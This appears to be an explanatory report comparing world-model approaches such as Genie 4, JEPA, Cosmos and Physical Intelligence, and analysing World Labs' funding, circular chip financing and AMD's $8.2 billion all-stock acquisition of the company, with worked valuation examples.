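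To train such a model, researchers show it videos, have it predict what comes next, and adjust it to reduce the error. Most videos come with no record of anyone's actions, so the first Genie, in 2024, used a second network to infer from neighbouring frames which of a few possible actions best explained the change. Google has published much less about how it trained the later versions.

Google opened Genie 3 to its AI Ultra subscribers in the United States on 29 January 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). This was a week after the January report, so investors still negotiating with World Labs could try a rival product. Genie 4 followed on 27 October, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to Ultra subscribers on 18 November. Genie 4 adds sound and characters that can talk. One of Google's Gemini models monitors the frames as they appear, plans what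 should happen next, and checks whether it happened.

Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a limit of about one minute of continuous interaction. A Marble world lasts much longer, because a user can save it as a file and reopen it a year later.

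Genie 4's main weakness is that things change when they shouldn't. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects examples that viewers spotted in Google's demonstrations. A castle tower turned from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist acquired a helmet although the prompt said he had none. These are casual observations, but Google chose the footage, so ordinary results are unlikely to be better. Google also lists drifting details among the model's limitations. Its launch examples include collisions and falling objects that look right, but Popular AI points out that they include no test comparing these with measured movements.

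### Joint-embedding models predict a description

A video model has to draw every leaf on a tree, although nobody can predict how each leaf will move and a robot rarely needs that detail. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that a model should instead predict a short description of the next moment. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a network uses to describe a picture.

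Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version. An encoder turns the picture at time t into an embedding z, and a predictor uses that embedding and the robot's action to estimate the next one, ẑ:

zₜ = encoder(pictureₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = predictor(zₜ, actionₜ)

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × R(Z)

Training adjusts both networks to make the loss small. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. If each embedding had only two numbers, a predicted embedding of (0.6, 0.2) and an actual one of (0.5, 0.4) would give 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05.

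With that term alone, the encoder could give every picture the same numbers. The prediction would always be correct, but the robot couldn't tell a full cup from an empty one. Researchers call this collapse. The second term prevents it because R(Z) is large when the embeddings of many different pictures, Z, bunch together, and small when they spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. The weight λ, normally 0.1 in *LeWorldModel*, sets how much R(Z) counts.

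To use the model, an engineer supplies a picture of the goal, such as a block in its final position. The program then searches for a plan:

1. It makes up many random sequences of actions.
2. The predictor estimates the embedding that each sequence would lead to.
3. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, and tries new ones similar to them.
4. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new picture, and the search begins again.

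*LeWorldModel* is small enough to train on one graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large ready-made encoder, and its success rates were competitive on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into place.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested whether the method improves with size. At Meta, they trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They avoided collapse by using an encoder that was already trained and leaving it unchanged. The prediction error followed a formula:

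error = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

C is the amount of computation used in training, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Robots also completed more tasks as the error fell. On a real robot arm, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Such a formula is valuable to an investor because it lets a company estimate how much better a larger model will be before paying to train it. The formula may not apply to every JEPA, since the researchers' models scaled predictably with the newest version of Meta's encoder but not with the previous one.

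A JEPA's main weakness is that it does not produce pictures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, notes that ordinary software cannot interpret its output either. A film-maker or game studio would have no use for it. Robots can use it, but they have to wait while the computer repeatedly searches for a plan, a delay that *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) identifies in V-JEPA 2, one of Meta's earlier models.

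LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs in Paris to develop the idea. The results above come from Meta and universities, so they support the method but don't show what AMI has built. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that companies in the field, including AMI, were still vague about their products, probably to avoid giving competitors ideas.

### Nvidia's Cosmos generates footage for robots and cars

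Nvidia introduced Cosmos in January 2025 as a family of models for companies that develop robots and self-driving cars. Cosmos Predict takes text, a picture or a short video and generates video of what might happen next. Cosmos Transfer takes a rough simulation, supplied as depth maps or outlines, and makes it look real. A car company can use it to show one simulated drive in snow, in fog or at night.

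Version 2.5 of Predict, from late 2025, learned from about 200 million video clips. It uses the same kind of diffusion as Atlas, with this loss:

loss = ‖estimated direction − (noise − original video)‖²

Nvidia reported that version 2.5 of Transfer produced better video than its predecessor despite being 3.5 times smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. Training favors video that resembles the training clips and includes no check on forces or the weights of objects. In its first paper on Cosmos, Nvidia acknowledged that objects could vanish and that contact between them was often inaccurate. Yunzhu Li of SceniX objected to using video models to train robots for the same reason.

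Cosmos may be a bigger commercial threat to World Labs than its accuracy suggests. Nvidia can afford to let developers download the models for free because developers need chips to run them, and Nvidia sells those chips. World Labs had to charge for its models or find a buyer that could profit from them in another way. Nvidia also works with other developers of world models. Oreskovic mentions Wayve, which builds them for self-driving cars.

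### Physical Intelligence's models output movements

Physical Intelligence's models output a robot's next movements directly, without simulating the world first. They take in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". The company's first general model, π0, appeared in October 2024. It learned mainly from recordings of people steering robots through tasks, using a loss like the one for Cosmos but applied to recorded movements instead of video.

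A later model, π0.7, folded clothes with two industrial arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). It had used those arms for other tasks but had learned to fold only on much smaller ones. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer between robots, but it doesn't show how often the folding fails. The company reported in November 2025 that letting robots learn from practice as well as demonstrations roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks.

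The weakness is the supply of data, because someone has to operate a robot to record each demonstration. Good general models may also not be enough to build a business. In a post that Dina quotes, Physical Intelligence wrote that construction, surgery and warehouse work would each take "an entire company". It therefore offers its models to other developers, who can adapt them to their own robots.

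### How the approaches compare

| Model | Does the world persist? | What can change in it? | Physical accuracy | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Yes, as a file | The viewpoint | Rough scale, no forces | About $1.26 per world, then very little |
| Atlas | Yes, if exported as splats | The viewpoint | Average error of about 2.5% in position, no forces | A cloud server during live use |
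| Genie 4 | For one or two minutes | Viewpoint, objects, weather, characters | Plausible but unmeasured | Google's servers during use |
| Cosmos | For the length of the clip | Whatever the developer specifies | Plausible, with errors in contact | Chips to generate each clip |
| JEPA | No visible world | Whatever the robot's actions affect | Enough for simple grasping and lifting | A search before each set of movements |
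| Physical Intelligence | No visible world | The real surroundings | Tested directly on real objects | A computer for each robot, plus new demonstrations |

World Labs has a clear lead in persistence, which lets an engineer test two robots in identical surroundings. Genie is much better at simulating events. A user can add a character or start a storm, while Marble's worlds are static. But each Genie visitor needs a share of a server, so a saved Marble world is much cheaper to show to a million people.

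None of these models has matched the physical accuracy an engineer gets by measuring an object and entering its weight and friction into a simulator. That left an opening for World Labs in robotics, where it had little to offer beyond scenery in January. It tried to fill that opening in July by buying SceniX.

### The dispute over language, video and abstract prediction

Fei-Fei Li claims that language alone is not enough. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a July 2026 conference that LeCun goes further and considers large language models a dead end. Others expect the models behind today's chatbots and video generators to pick up physical skills as they grow. Genie researchers interviewed in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* compare world models with language models in 2021, shortly before ChatGPT made them famous.

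The best evidence against LeCun's position is that models built on language models can control real robots, at least on simple tasks. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) took models trained on pictures and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of robots, with each movement written as a string of numbers. When someone asked for the extinct animal, the robot picked up a toy dinosaur, a connection the model had learned from the web. Someone who thought language models were a dead end for physical tasks would not have expected web text to help a robot this much. But the web data did not teach the robot any new movements, so the robot could only apply the skills in the recordings to new objects and instructions.

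The result is easier to reconcile with Li's claim because RT-2 learned from pictures and robot recordings as well as text. Much of the argument depends on what counts as a language model. If the term covers any large model that started with text and later took in pictures, video and robot data, supporters of language models may turn out to be right, but only because those models added the kind of data Li said was missing.

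*RoboJEPA* is encouraging for LeCun because one model controlled real robots using only a picture of the goal, and larger models did better. *From Generation to Simulation* also cites a study which found that training a model to predict, rather than to redraw what it sees, makes its internal description useful for choosing actions. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's own circle in May showed that current JEPA models are brittle. The tasks in *RoboJEPA*, such as grasping and lifting, are also simple. To settle the matter, researchers would need to run a JEPA, a language model and a video model on the same robot with the same tasks.

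Video models have an advantage in data because the internet holds an enormous amount of video. But *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out that watching video does not by itself teach a model what a robot's actions will do. A clip of a door swinging open may not show whether a person or the wind pushed it, or how hard. The first Genie could infer an action like "move left" from video, which is enough for a game, but controlling a gripper requires knowing how hard to squeeze. JEPA has the same problem, which is why Zholus and colleagues needed 6,692 hours of recordings that included the robots' actions. If such recordings are the main shortage, companies with many robots in use have an advantage over both World Labs and Google.

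The approaches are merging. Google uses Gemini to plan the events that Genie then shows, and Google research director Tejas Kulkarni expects more of these "hybrid world models", according to the report quoted by Slashdot. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a single network that both predicts embeddings, like a JEPA, and outputs movements, like Physical Intelligence's models. World Labs' Atlas can also work with a language-based agent, as it did in ifanr's test.

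This is mixed news for anyone who bought World Labs shares at the January price. If the approaches merge, a large company that already has language and video models can add spatial ability to them, as Google has started to do. But developers will need places to test robots whichever method controls them, so World Labs could sell its scenes to companies using any of the approaches.

### What investors paid

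Few of these companies have published full terms. In the table, "announced" means the company disclosed the funding, and "reported" means the terms come from the press. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation | Pre- or post-money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | Late 2025 | $600 million | $5.6 billion | Not stated | Reported |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | – | $14 billion | Not stated | Reported |
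| World Labs | January 2026 | Up to $500 million | About $5 billion | Not stated | Reported talks |
| World Labs | February 2026 | $1 billion | – | – | Announced |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion | Pre-money | Announced |
| Physical Intelligence | March 2026 | About $1 billion | Over $11 billion | Post-money | Reported talks |
| Physical Intelligence | Later in 2026 | – | $11.5 billion | Not stated | Reported |
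| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | Not stated | Reported |
| Psibot | July 2026 | – | $1.48 billion | Not stated | Reported |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | Not stated | Reported |
| Physical Intelligence | October 2026 | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | Not stated | Reported talks |

Skild AI makes software that helps robots learn. The figures for three smaller companies come from Dotson's *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation to build general intelligence* (2026), Dina's *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Humanoid is the least comparable because it builds whole robots.

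In March, Bloomberg's sources said Physical Intelligence was in talks to raise money at a valuation of more than $11 billion, and Bloomberg later reported that the company had raised money at $11.5 billion. A leaked valuation can therefore be close to the final one, which makes the $5 billion figure for World Labs somewhat more believable. But this is only one case, and both numbers come from Bloomberg's reporting.

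AMI Labs is the closest match to World Labs, as another young company built around a famous researcher and a theory about what language models lack. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) notes that it was less than three months old. Its new investors bought about 23% of it:

1.03 ÷ (3.5 + 1.03) = 22.7%

If World Labs raised its $1 billion at the January price, its pre-money valuation was $4 billion or $5 billion, depending on whether the reported $5 billion included the new money. That is $0.5 billion or $1.5 billion more than AMI's. Very roughly, investors paid this difference for two years of work, a product on sale and the team that built it. The rest is roughly what they would pay for a well-known scientist with a plan. Compared with AMI's valuation, $5 billion was not excessive, though AMI's could also have been too high.

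Revenue doesn't explain the prices well. Skild said in September that its sales had reached a yearly rate of more than $100 million. Its January valuation was at most about 140 times that rate. At that multiple, World Labs would have needed about $36 million in yearly revenue to justify $5 billion. According to Bloomberg's sources, Physical Intelligence had no revenue in October, when investors were discussing a $20 billion valuation.

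Working on robots or world models was not enough to earn a $5 billion valuation. Psibot, one of the smaller companies, also builds world models for robots, but investors valued it at less than a third of that. Part of the gap may exist because Psibot is in Shanghai and many American investors avoid Chinese AI companies. The founders' reputations probably explain more of it, given how much investors paid for AMI before it had a product.

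Prices across the field were also rising. The $20 billion under discussion for Physical Intelligence in October was 74% above its previous valuation. AMD's $8.2 billion for World Labs was 64% above the January figure, after a similar interval. Much of the increase at World Labs could therefore reflect the general rise rather than a change in its own prospects.

The prices in the table are not fully independent, because some of these companies share investors. Nvidia invested in both World Labs and AMI while developing its own Cosmos models, and Jeff Bezos backed both AMI and Physical Intelligence. Investors who hold several of these companies have a reason to accept high prices at each, because every new round supports the value of the others. The table also leaves out startups that tried to raise money and failed. It can show that $5 billion was a normal price for a prominent company in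 this field in early 2026, but not whether the whole field was overpriced, because that depends on revenue most of these companies had yet to earn.

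## The $1 billion round and what each investor gained

On 18 February 2026, World Labs announced that it had raised $1 billion in new funding. It named six of the investors: the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, the design software company Autodesk, the fund manager Fidelity Management & Research Company, the internet company Sea, and Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropy organisation. World Labs did not give a valuation or name a lead investor, who usually negotiates the price.

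The 2026 round brought World Labs' total funding to about $1.23 billion, because the company had already raised $230 million in 2024. Construction Dive, a trade publication for builders, mistakenly gives the total as $1 billion. World Labs' post about the round does not name Andreessen Horowitz as a backer, although The Decoder's *Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises one billion dollars for "spatial intelligence"* lists the firm and credits the post. The firm may still have invested, since the post's list of investors includes the phrase "among others".

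### The price of the round

World Labs raised $1 billion, twice the highest figure Bloomberg's sources had mentioned in January. The effect of the increase on the valuation depends on how the round grew.

| How the round may have doubled | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|
| The post-money valuation stayed at $5 billion and the share price fell | $5 billion |
| The share price stayed the same, and January's $5 billion included $500 million of new money | $5.5 billion |
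| The share price stayed the same, and January's $5 billion excluded the new money | $6 billion |
| New investors still bought 10% of the company | $10 billion |

The $10 billion case is unlikely. AMD took part in the round, so it probably knew the price. Seven months later, it agreed to buy the whole company for $8.2 billion.

The round's stage gives another rough estimate. AMD wrote that its venture arm first invested in World Labs' Series B, so the February round was presumably a Series C. If the new investors bought 14.1%, the median stake in an AI company's Series C in 2025, the post-money valuation was about $7.1 billion. But few Series C rounds are close to $1 billion, so the median is a weak guide. At most, we can say that a valuation between $5 billion and $7 billion fits what is known.

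Reporters could not get the figure either. Autodesk declined to give TechCrunch details of the wider round, and World Labs did not immediately reply to questions from TechCrunch or, according to Singh, from Reuters.

Mutual fund filings sometimes reveal a private company's share price, because American funds list their holdings, often with the number of shares and what they cost. In a hypothetical case, a fund that paid $2 million for 100,000 shares paid $20 each. If the company had 250 million fully diluted shares, its valuation was $5 billion. The cost is more useful here than the fund's latest estimate of the shares' value, which may have changed since the purchase. The company's total share count has to come from another source, such as its certificate of incorporation, which usually gives only the maximum number of shares it may issue.

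### Venture firms, Fidelity and state-linked funds

Some investors could gain only if their shares became more valuable. Venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, NEA and Radical Ventures invest other people's money and keep part of the profit. Most startups return little, so the firms need a few very large successes to make up for the rest. *Fei-Fei Li World Models and the Multiverse*, a conversation with Li published by Andreessen Horowitz, presents world models as a technology that could change robotics, creative work and the way people use computers. That range suits a venture firm because success in one of these uses might repay the investment many times over.

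The 2024 investors gained from the February round even if they bought nothing, provided the share price had risen. Keeping their percentage of the company would have been expensive. If the new shares made up 20% of World Labs, a firm that had owned 10% would have dropped to 8%. To stay at 10%, it would have had to buy a tenth of the round for $100 million, which is 43% of the total World Labs raised in 2024.

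Fidelity manages mutual funds, which let ordinary savers own a mixture of investments. A fund that buys shares before a company goes public can benefit from growth that public shareholders miss. But savers can withdraw their money on any working day, while shares in a startup may take years to sell. American rules therefore let a mutual fund keep at most 15% of its assets in investments that are hard to sell.

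Fidelity's participation is better evidence than AMD's or Autodesk's that the price was reasonable, because Fidelity had no chips or software to sell to World Labs. But the size of its investment is unknown, and a large fund manager can put a few million dollars into a risky company without being very confident in it.

World Labs' website lists three state-linked funds among its backers: Temasek, from Singapore; Sanabil, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund; and the Abu Dhabi Investment Council (ADIC). It is unclear when any of them invested. Funds like these can wait longer for a return than a venture firm, which normally has to repay its investors after about ten years. Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi also want income that doesn't depend on oil, and a stake in World Labs serves that aim directly. Both are building data centres for AI, and the stake might also help with that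 if World Labs rented space in them, but there is no evidence that anyone discussed this.

Sea falls between the financial investors and the companies with a use for the technology. It owns the games publisher Garena and the shopping service Shopee, so it could use Marble to create game scenery or show products in 3D. This is a guess based on Sea's businesses, since World Labs didn't say in its announcement why any company invested.

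### What Autodesk got for $200 million

Autodesk makes software for designing buildings, machines and visual effects. It is a strategic investor, meaning it invested partly to help its own business. It put in $200 million, a fifth of the round. A company spokesperson quoted by Construction Dive said this was Autodesk's largest investment in a startup so far.

Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, said in a statement on the day of the announcement that language models had made remarkable progress but that designing a bridge or a complicated part requires AI that can reason in three dimensions. Besides its shares, Autodesk received an advisory role at World Labs and "close collaboration at the research and model level". It expected to exchange ideas with World Labs and help shape the direction of its work.

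Autodesk's chief scientist, Daron Green, told TechCrunch that Autodesk and World Labs had not yet decided what form the partnership would take, but that either might use the other's models. A customer could sketch an office in World Labs' software and then design the desk in Autodesk's, or design a desk first and place it in a room generated from a sentence by World Labs' model.

Autodesk had its own models to contribute. It was developing "neural CAD", which learns from geometric data and generates working 3D designs instead of pictures, and had been training models to animate characters. Green described an animated dog that responds to the ground it crosses, and suggested that World Labs could supply the world around it. Animated characters would fill a gap in Marble, which generates static worlds and handles people and animals poorly.

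The companies planned to start with media and entertainment, although Anagnost's statement was mostly about infrastructure, housing and manufacturing. The choice makes sense because Marble suited film sets better than engineering. Autodesk also worked with most large media production companies already, so it could offer them a combined product.

World Labs gained money, advice and access to Autodesk's models, but Green said the agreement did not include data sharing. The detailed designs that Autodesk's customers produce every day might have helped World Labs most, because a shortage of 3D data is one of the main obstacles for world models. But those designs are often trade secrets, and an architect or car maker might leave Autodesk if it passed them to a startup.

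TechCrunch called Autodesk's $200 million investment a signal that Marble had commercial appeal. The signal was fairly weak, because Autodesk was buying shares and research access rather than Marble subscriptions.

Anagnost also contrasted the partnership with the industry's spending on ever-larger models and data centres. This is somewhat at odds with World Labs' argument for RTFM, that simple methods outperform others as they get more data and computing power.

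### AMD, Nvidia and the demand for chips

AMD's venture arm invested in World Labs in 2024 and again in February 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) confirms that it represented AMD in the February deal. Neither company published the size of AMD's investment. Oreskovic reports that Li later described AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as an early investor. Li may have meant AMD's venture arm, and it is unclear whether Su also invested her own money.

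In 2025, between the two investments, the companies began what World Labs calls "a deep technical partnership". They started by adapting World Labs' models to train and run efficiently on AMD's GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. Many AI programs rely on software made for Nvidia's chips, and moving them to AMD's software, ROCm, can take weeks. *AMD Unveils Faster AI Chip at CES* (zhangxinyue, 2026) reports that the partners said at the CES technology fair in January 2026 that a World Labs model had run on AMD's MI325X chip in under a week and that its performance had risen more than fourfold. That is good evidence that the move was practical, but it does not show that AMD's chips were faster or cheaper for World Labs than Nvidia's.

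AMD gained an example to show other customers, since developers who hear that World Labs switched in a week may be more willing to try. It also gained information about how AI workloads are changing. *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD gave this as a reason for the later purchase, saying World Labs' expertise would help it plan future products. Designing a chip takes years, so a supplier benefits from knowing early what kinds of model its customers will want to run.

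Companies that run models for generating video or 3D worlds could also become very large customers for chipmakers. In *AMD at CES 2026*, Rev's transcript of AMD's presentation, Amit Jain, the head of the video company Luma AI, estimates that a ten-second video takes about 100,000 tokens, compared with 200 to 300 for a chatbot's reply. Jain said that AMD's chips already handled 60% of the computing Luma needed to run its models, and that Luma would expand the partnership about tenfold in 2026. If world models became as popular as chatbots, chipmakers would profit no matter which company made the best one.

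This may explain why AMD and Nvidia also invested in Runway, a rival whose model lets robotics companies test their software in simulations. Both joined Runway's $315 million round days before World Labs' announcement, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026). Their investment in World Labs is therefore weak evidence that they expected it to beat its rivals.

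### How circular financing works

When a supplier invests in a startup that then buys the supplier's products, some of the money comes back. People call this circular financing. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

1. A chipmaker pays $100 million for 10% of a startup, which gives the startup a post-money valuation of $1 billion.
2. The startup spends $80 million of this on the chipmaker's chips.
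3. The chipmaker reports $80 million of extra revenue. The chips cost $40 million to make, so it also reports $40 million of extra profit.
4. The startup uses the chips to train a better model, and new investors agree to a pre-money valuation of $2 billion. The chipmaker's stake is now worth $200 million on paper.
5. The chipmaker's own share price rises because its sales are growing, and it can more easily afford to invest in another customer.

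Altogether, the chipmaker has paid out $100 million for the shares and $40 million to make the chips, and received $80 million. Its net cost is $60 million. The result depends on what happens to the startup:

| | Startup reaches $2 billion | Startup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip revenue reported | $80 million | $80 million |
| Net cash spent | $60 million | $60 million |
| Value of the stake | $200 million | $0 |
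| Overall result | $140 million gain | $60 million loss |

The reported revenue is the same in both columns, so a reader can't tell from the chipmaker's sales alone whether the startup is doing well or failing while it spends the chipmaker's own money.

Circular financing can also raise the startup's valuation at the beginning. The chipmaker paid a net $60 million for its 10%, which is what an ordinary investor would pay at a valuation of $600 million. An investment fund that thought the startup was worth $600 million would refuse to invest at $1 billion, but the chipmaker could break even at that price. This works only if the investment causes the sale, because otherwise the chipmaker would have earned the $40 million profit on the chips without investing.

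The arrangement can be sound. Car makers lend customers money to buy cars, and the loans are good business as long as the customers have wages to repay them. Similarly, a startup that uses its chips to earn $150 million from film studios has income that didn't come from its supplier. The arrangement is risky when the startup has few customers and pays for each new set of chips with another investment from its supplier. If the startup fails, the supplier loses both its stake and a buyer.

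AMD has a much larger arrangement of this kind with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AMD said that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of AMD chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD may also pay Anthropic for Claude, which it plans to use widely in its engineering work. The deal differs from the worst case because Anthropic has many paying customers of its own, but AMD still announced the investment and the chip deal together.

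### The Bank of England's warning and AMD's answer to doubts

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that this financing was connecting more parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one part more likely to spread to others.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. The Bank put their debts and other commitments at over $4 trillion. Some of those commitments are leases and guarantees that support separate companies set up to finance data centres. These do not appear as debt in the cloud companies' own accounts, so investors may not know how much a cloud company would owe if demand for AI fell.

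The February round was equal to about 0.3% of the value of those bonds. It also seems to have consisted of shares, which are safer for the financial system than debt. If World Labs had failed, its shareholders would have lost their money, but only those who had borrowed to invest would have had to repay anyone. The Bank's warning is more relevant to the companies around World Labs. It expected demand for AI financing to grow in 2027 and to draw on private shares as well as bonds and loans. If the big technology companies fell in value, strategic investors would have less to spend on startups.

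On stage at CES in January, ten months before the Bank's report, AMD's Su mentioned people who wonder whether the demand for AI computing is real, and asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to respond. Brockman said OpenAI had tripled its computing every year for the past couple of years and had tripled its revenue too. He also said its teams fight over computing whenever they want to release something new. Su later said every AMD customer needed more computing.

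Brockman's point about revenue is stronger because revenue is money from outside the loop. Still, revenue can triple and remain far below what a company spends on chips. A shortage of computing inside OpenAI shows that its staff have uses for more chips, but not that customers will pay enough to cover the cost. Brockman was also a customer speaking at a supplier's event. The exchange is a better response to the claim that nobody needs the chips than to the worry about who is paying for them.

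### Evidence of a loop at World Labs

The main evidence for a loop is AMD's post of 19 March, a month after the round. In it, AMD announced its investment and said that World Labs was expanding its computing on AMD's Instinct GPUs. The two companies were also working together on marketing and sales, with help from cloud companies. So AMD was investing in World Labs while World Labs was using more AMD chips, which matches the first two steps of the invented example.

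Neither AMD nor World Labs has published how much AMD invested, how much World Labs spent on AMD's chips, or whether World Labs promised to spend the investment on them. World Labs may have rented the chips from a cloud company, in which case its money would have reached AMD only indirectly, when the cloud company bought more chips to meet the demand.

Other facts suggest that any loop was small. Autodesk supplied a fifth of the money and makes no chips, and neither do Fidelity, Sea or Emerson Collective. Nvidia, AMD's main rival, was also an investor, and World Labs had run RTFM on an Nvidia chip in October 2025, so it did not depend on one supplier. World Labs also had other uses for the money. In February it was hiring engineers to help robots map unfamiliar places while tracking their own position, according to SiliconANGLE.

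AMD's revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, so if World Labs had spent $300 million of the new money on AMD's chips in one year, the purchases would have added only about 1% to that total. The effect on World Labs' valuation could have been larger, since AMD might have accepted a higher share price in the hope of selling chips. But nobody outside the deal knows whether AMD influenced the price or accepted one that another investor had negotiated.

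AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. Once AMD owns World Labs, it can no longer count chips it supplies directly to the company as sales, because both are part of the same business. Higher chip revenue may have been one reason for AMD's earlier investments, but it is a poor explanation for buying the whole company.

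## The sale to AMD for $8.2 billion

On 28 September 2026, AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. It announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). World Labs had about 70 employees when it agreed to the sale, including the robotics specialists from SceniX. That number comes from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026).

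Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice president, reporting to Lisa Su. Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall lead the World Labs team with her. Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) reports that the team will continue its research on models and also work with AMD's engineers. Lilly (2026), in *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*, calls the deal AMD's second-largest acquisition, after Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips.

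The deal needed regulators' approval. US law generally requires both companies in a large acquisition to notify the antitrust authorities and then wait 30 days, so a closing after seven weeks suggests that no regulator opened a long investigation.

### How an all-stock deal works

In an all-stock deal, the buyer creates new shares in itself and exchanges them for the shares of the company it is buying. AMD therefore spent none of its cash on the price. Its existing shareholders paid instead, because each of them now owns a slightly smaller part of a company that includes World Labs. At the time of the agreement AMD was worth roughly $1 trillion:

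World Labs shareholders' part of AMD = 8.2 ÷ (1,000 + 8.2) = 0.8%

Someone who owned 1% of AMD before the purchase owns about 0.992% after it.

AMD's share price had nearly tripled in 2026. At January's price, $8.2 billion of shares would have been more than 2% of the company. The rise made World Labs cheaper for AMD only if AMD's shares were overpriced in September. If the share price was fair, paying $8.2 billion in shares cost AMD's owners as much as paying in cash would have.

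The share price can change between signing and closing, so the two sides have to decide who bears that risk. They can fix the number of shares or the value of the shares. Suppose AMD's shares cost $600 each at signing, which is an invented price:

| AMD share price at closing | If the number of shares is fixed | If the value is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $480 | 13.7 million shares, worth $6.6 billion | 17.1 million shares, worth $8.2 billion |
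| $600 | 13.7 million shares, worth $8.2 billion | 13.7 million shares, worth $8.2 billion |
| $720 | 13.7 million shares, worth $9.8 billion | 11.4 million shares, worth $8.2 billion |

If a contract fixes the number of AMD shares the sellers receive, they gain or lose as AMD's price moves. Fixing the value instead shifts that risk to AMD's existing shareholders, because AMD has to issue more shares if its price falls. Some contracts mix the two, for example by fixing the value but capping the number of shares the buyer must issue.

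AMD bought Xilinx with a fixed number of its own shares, 1.7234 for each Xilinx share. The deal was worth $35 billion when the companies announced it in October 2020 and about $49 billion when it closed in February 2022, because AMD's shares had risen.

World Labs gave no price in its announcement, and press reports give only the total, so it is unclear whether AMD fixed the value of the payment or the number of shares. Evertiq still used the $8.2 billion figure after the closing, which would fit a fixed value, but news outlets often keep quoting the figure from the signing. AMD's share price had much less time to move in the seven weeks between signing and closing than in the 16 months of the Xilinx deal. Even so, if the number of shares was fixed, a 10% change in the share price would have changed the value of the payment by $820 million.

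The sellers may also have to wait before they can sell their new shares. American rules generally require people who receive unregistered shares in a listed company to hold them for six months, unless the company registers them sooner. Shareholders in an all-stock deal can often defer tax until they sell the new shares.

### AMD's own stake and the employees' shares

AMD already owned part of World Labs through its venture arm. A buyer normally cancels such shares, since it would otherwise be paying itself. The size of AMD's stake is not public, and it is not certain whether the $8.2 billion includes the value of that stake. If AMD owned 5%, for example, and the figure includes its stake, the other shareholders would have received $7.8 billion. If the figure excludes it, they would have received the full $8.2 billion, and the price would have valued the whole company at $8.6 billion.

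It is also unclear what the employees must do to keep their shares. At most startups, shares vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. A buyer usually replaces unvested shares with its own, which vest on a similar schedule. It may also ask the founders to earn back, over several years, some of the shares they already owned outright.

AMD had a strong reason to ask for terms like these. The price came to about $117 million for each of World Labs' roughly 70 employees, any of whom could later leave for a rival. Li, Johnson and Mildenhall matter most because their reputations drew much of the early investment.

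Buyers sometimes include new share awards for employees in the announced price. If $1 billion of the $8.2 billion consisted of awards to employees for staying at AMD, World Labs' shareholders would have received only $7.2 billion, and the returns below would be about 12% lower.

### What the investors made

The return on the February round depends on its post-money valuation:

multiple of money invested = sale price ÷ post-money valuation

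The table covers both readings of January's $5 billion valuation, and the $7.1 billion valuation that the median Series C stake would imply. The last column is for someone who had held shares since 2024, when the company was reportedly worth $1 billion.

| February post-money valuation | February investors' multiple | Autodesk's $200 million became | 2024 holders' multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.64 | $328 million | 6.6 |
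| $6 billion | 1.37 | $273 million | 6.8 |
| $7.1 billion | 1.15 | $231 million | 7.0 |

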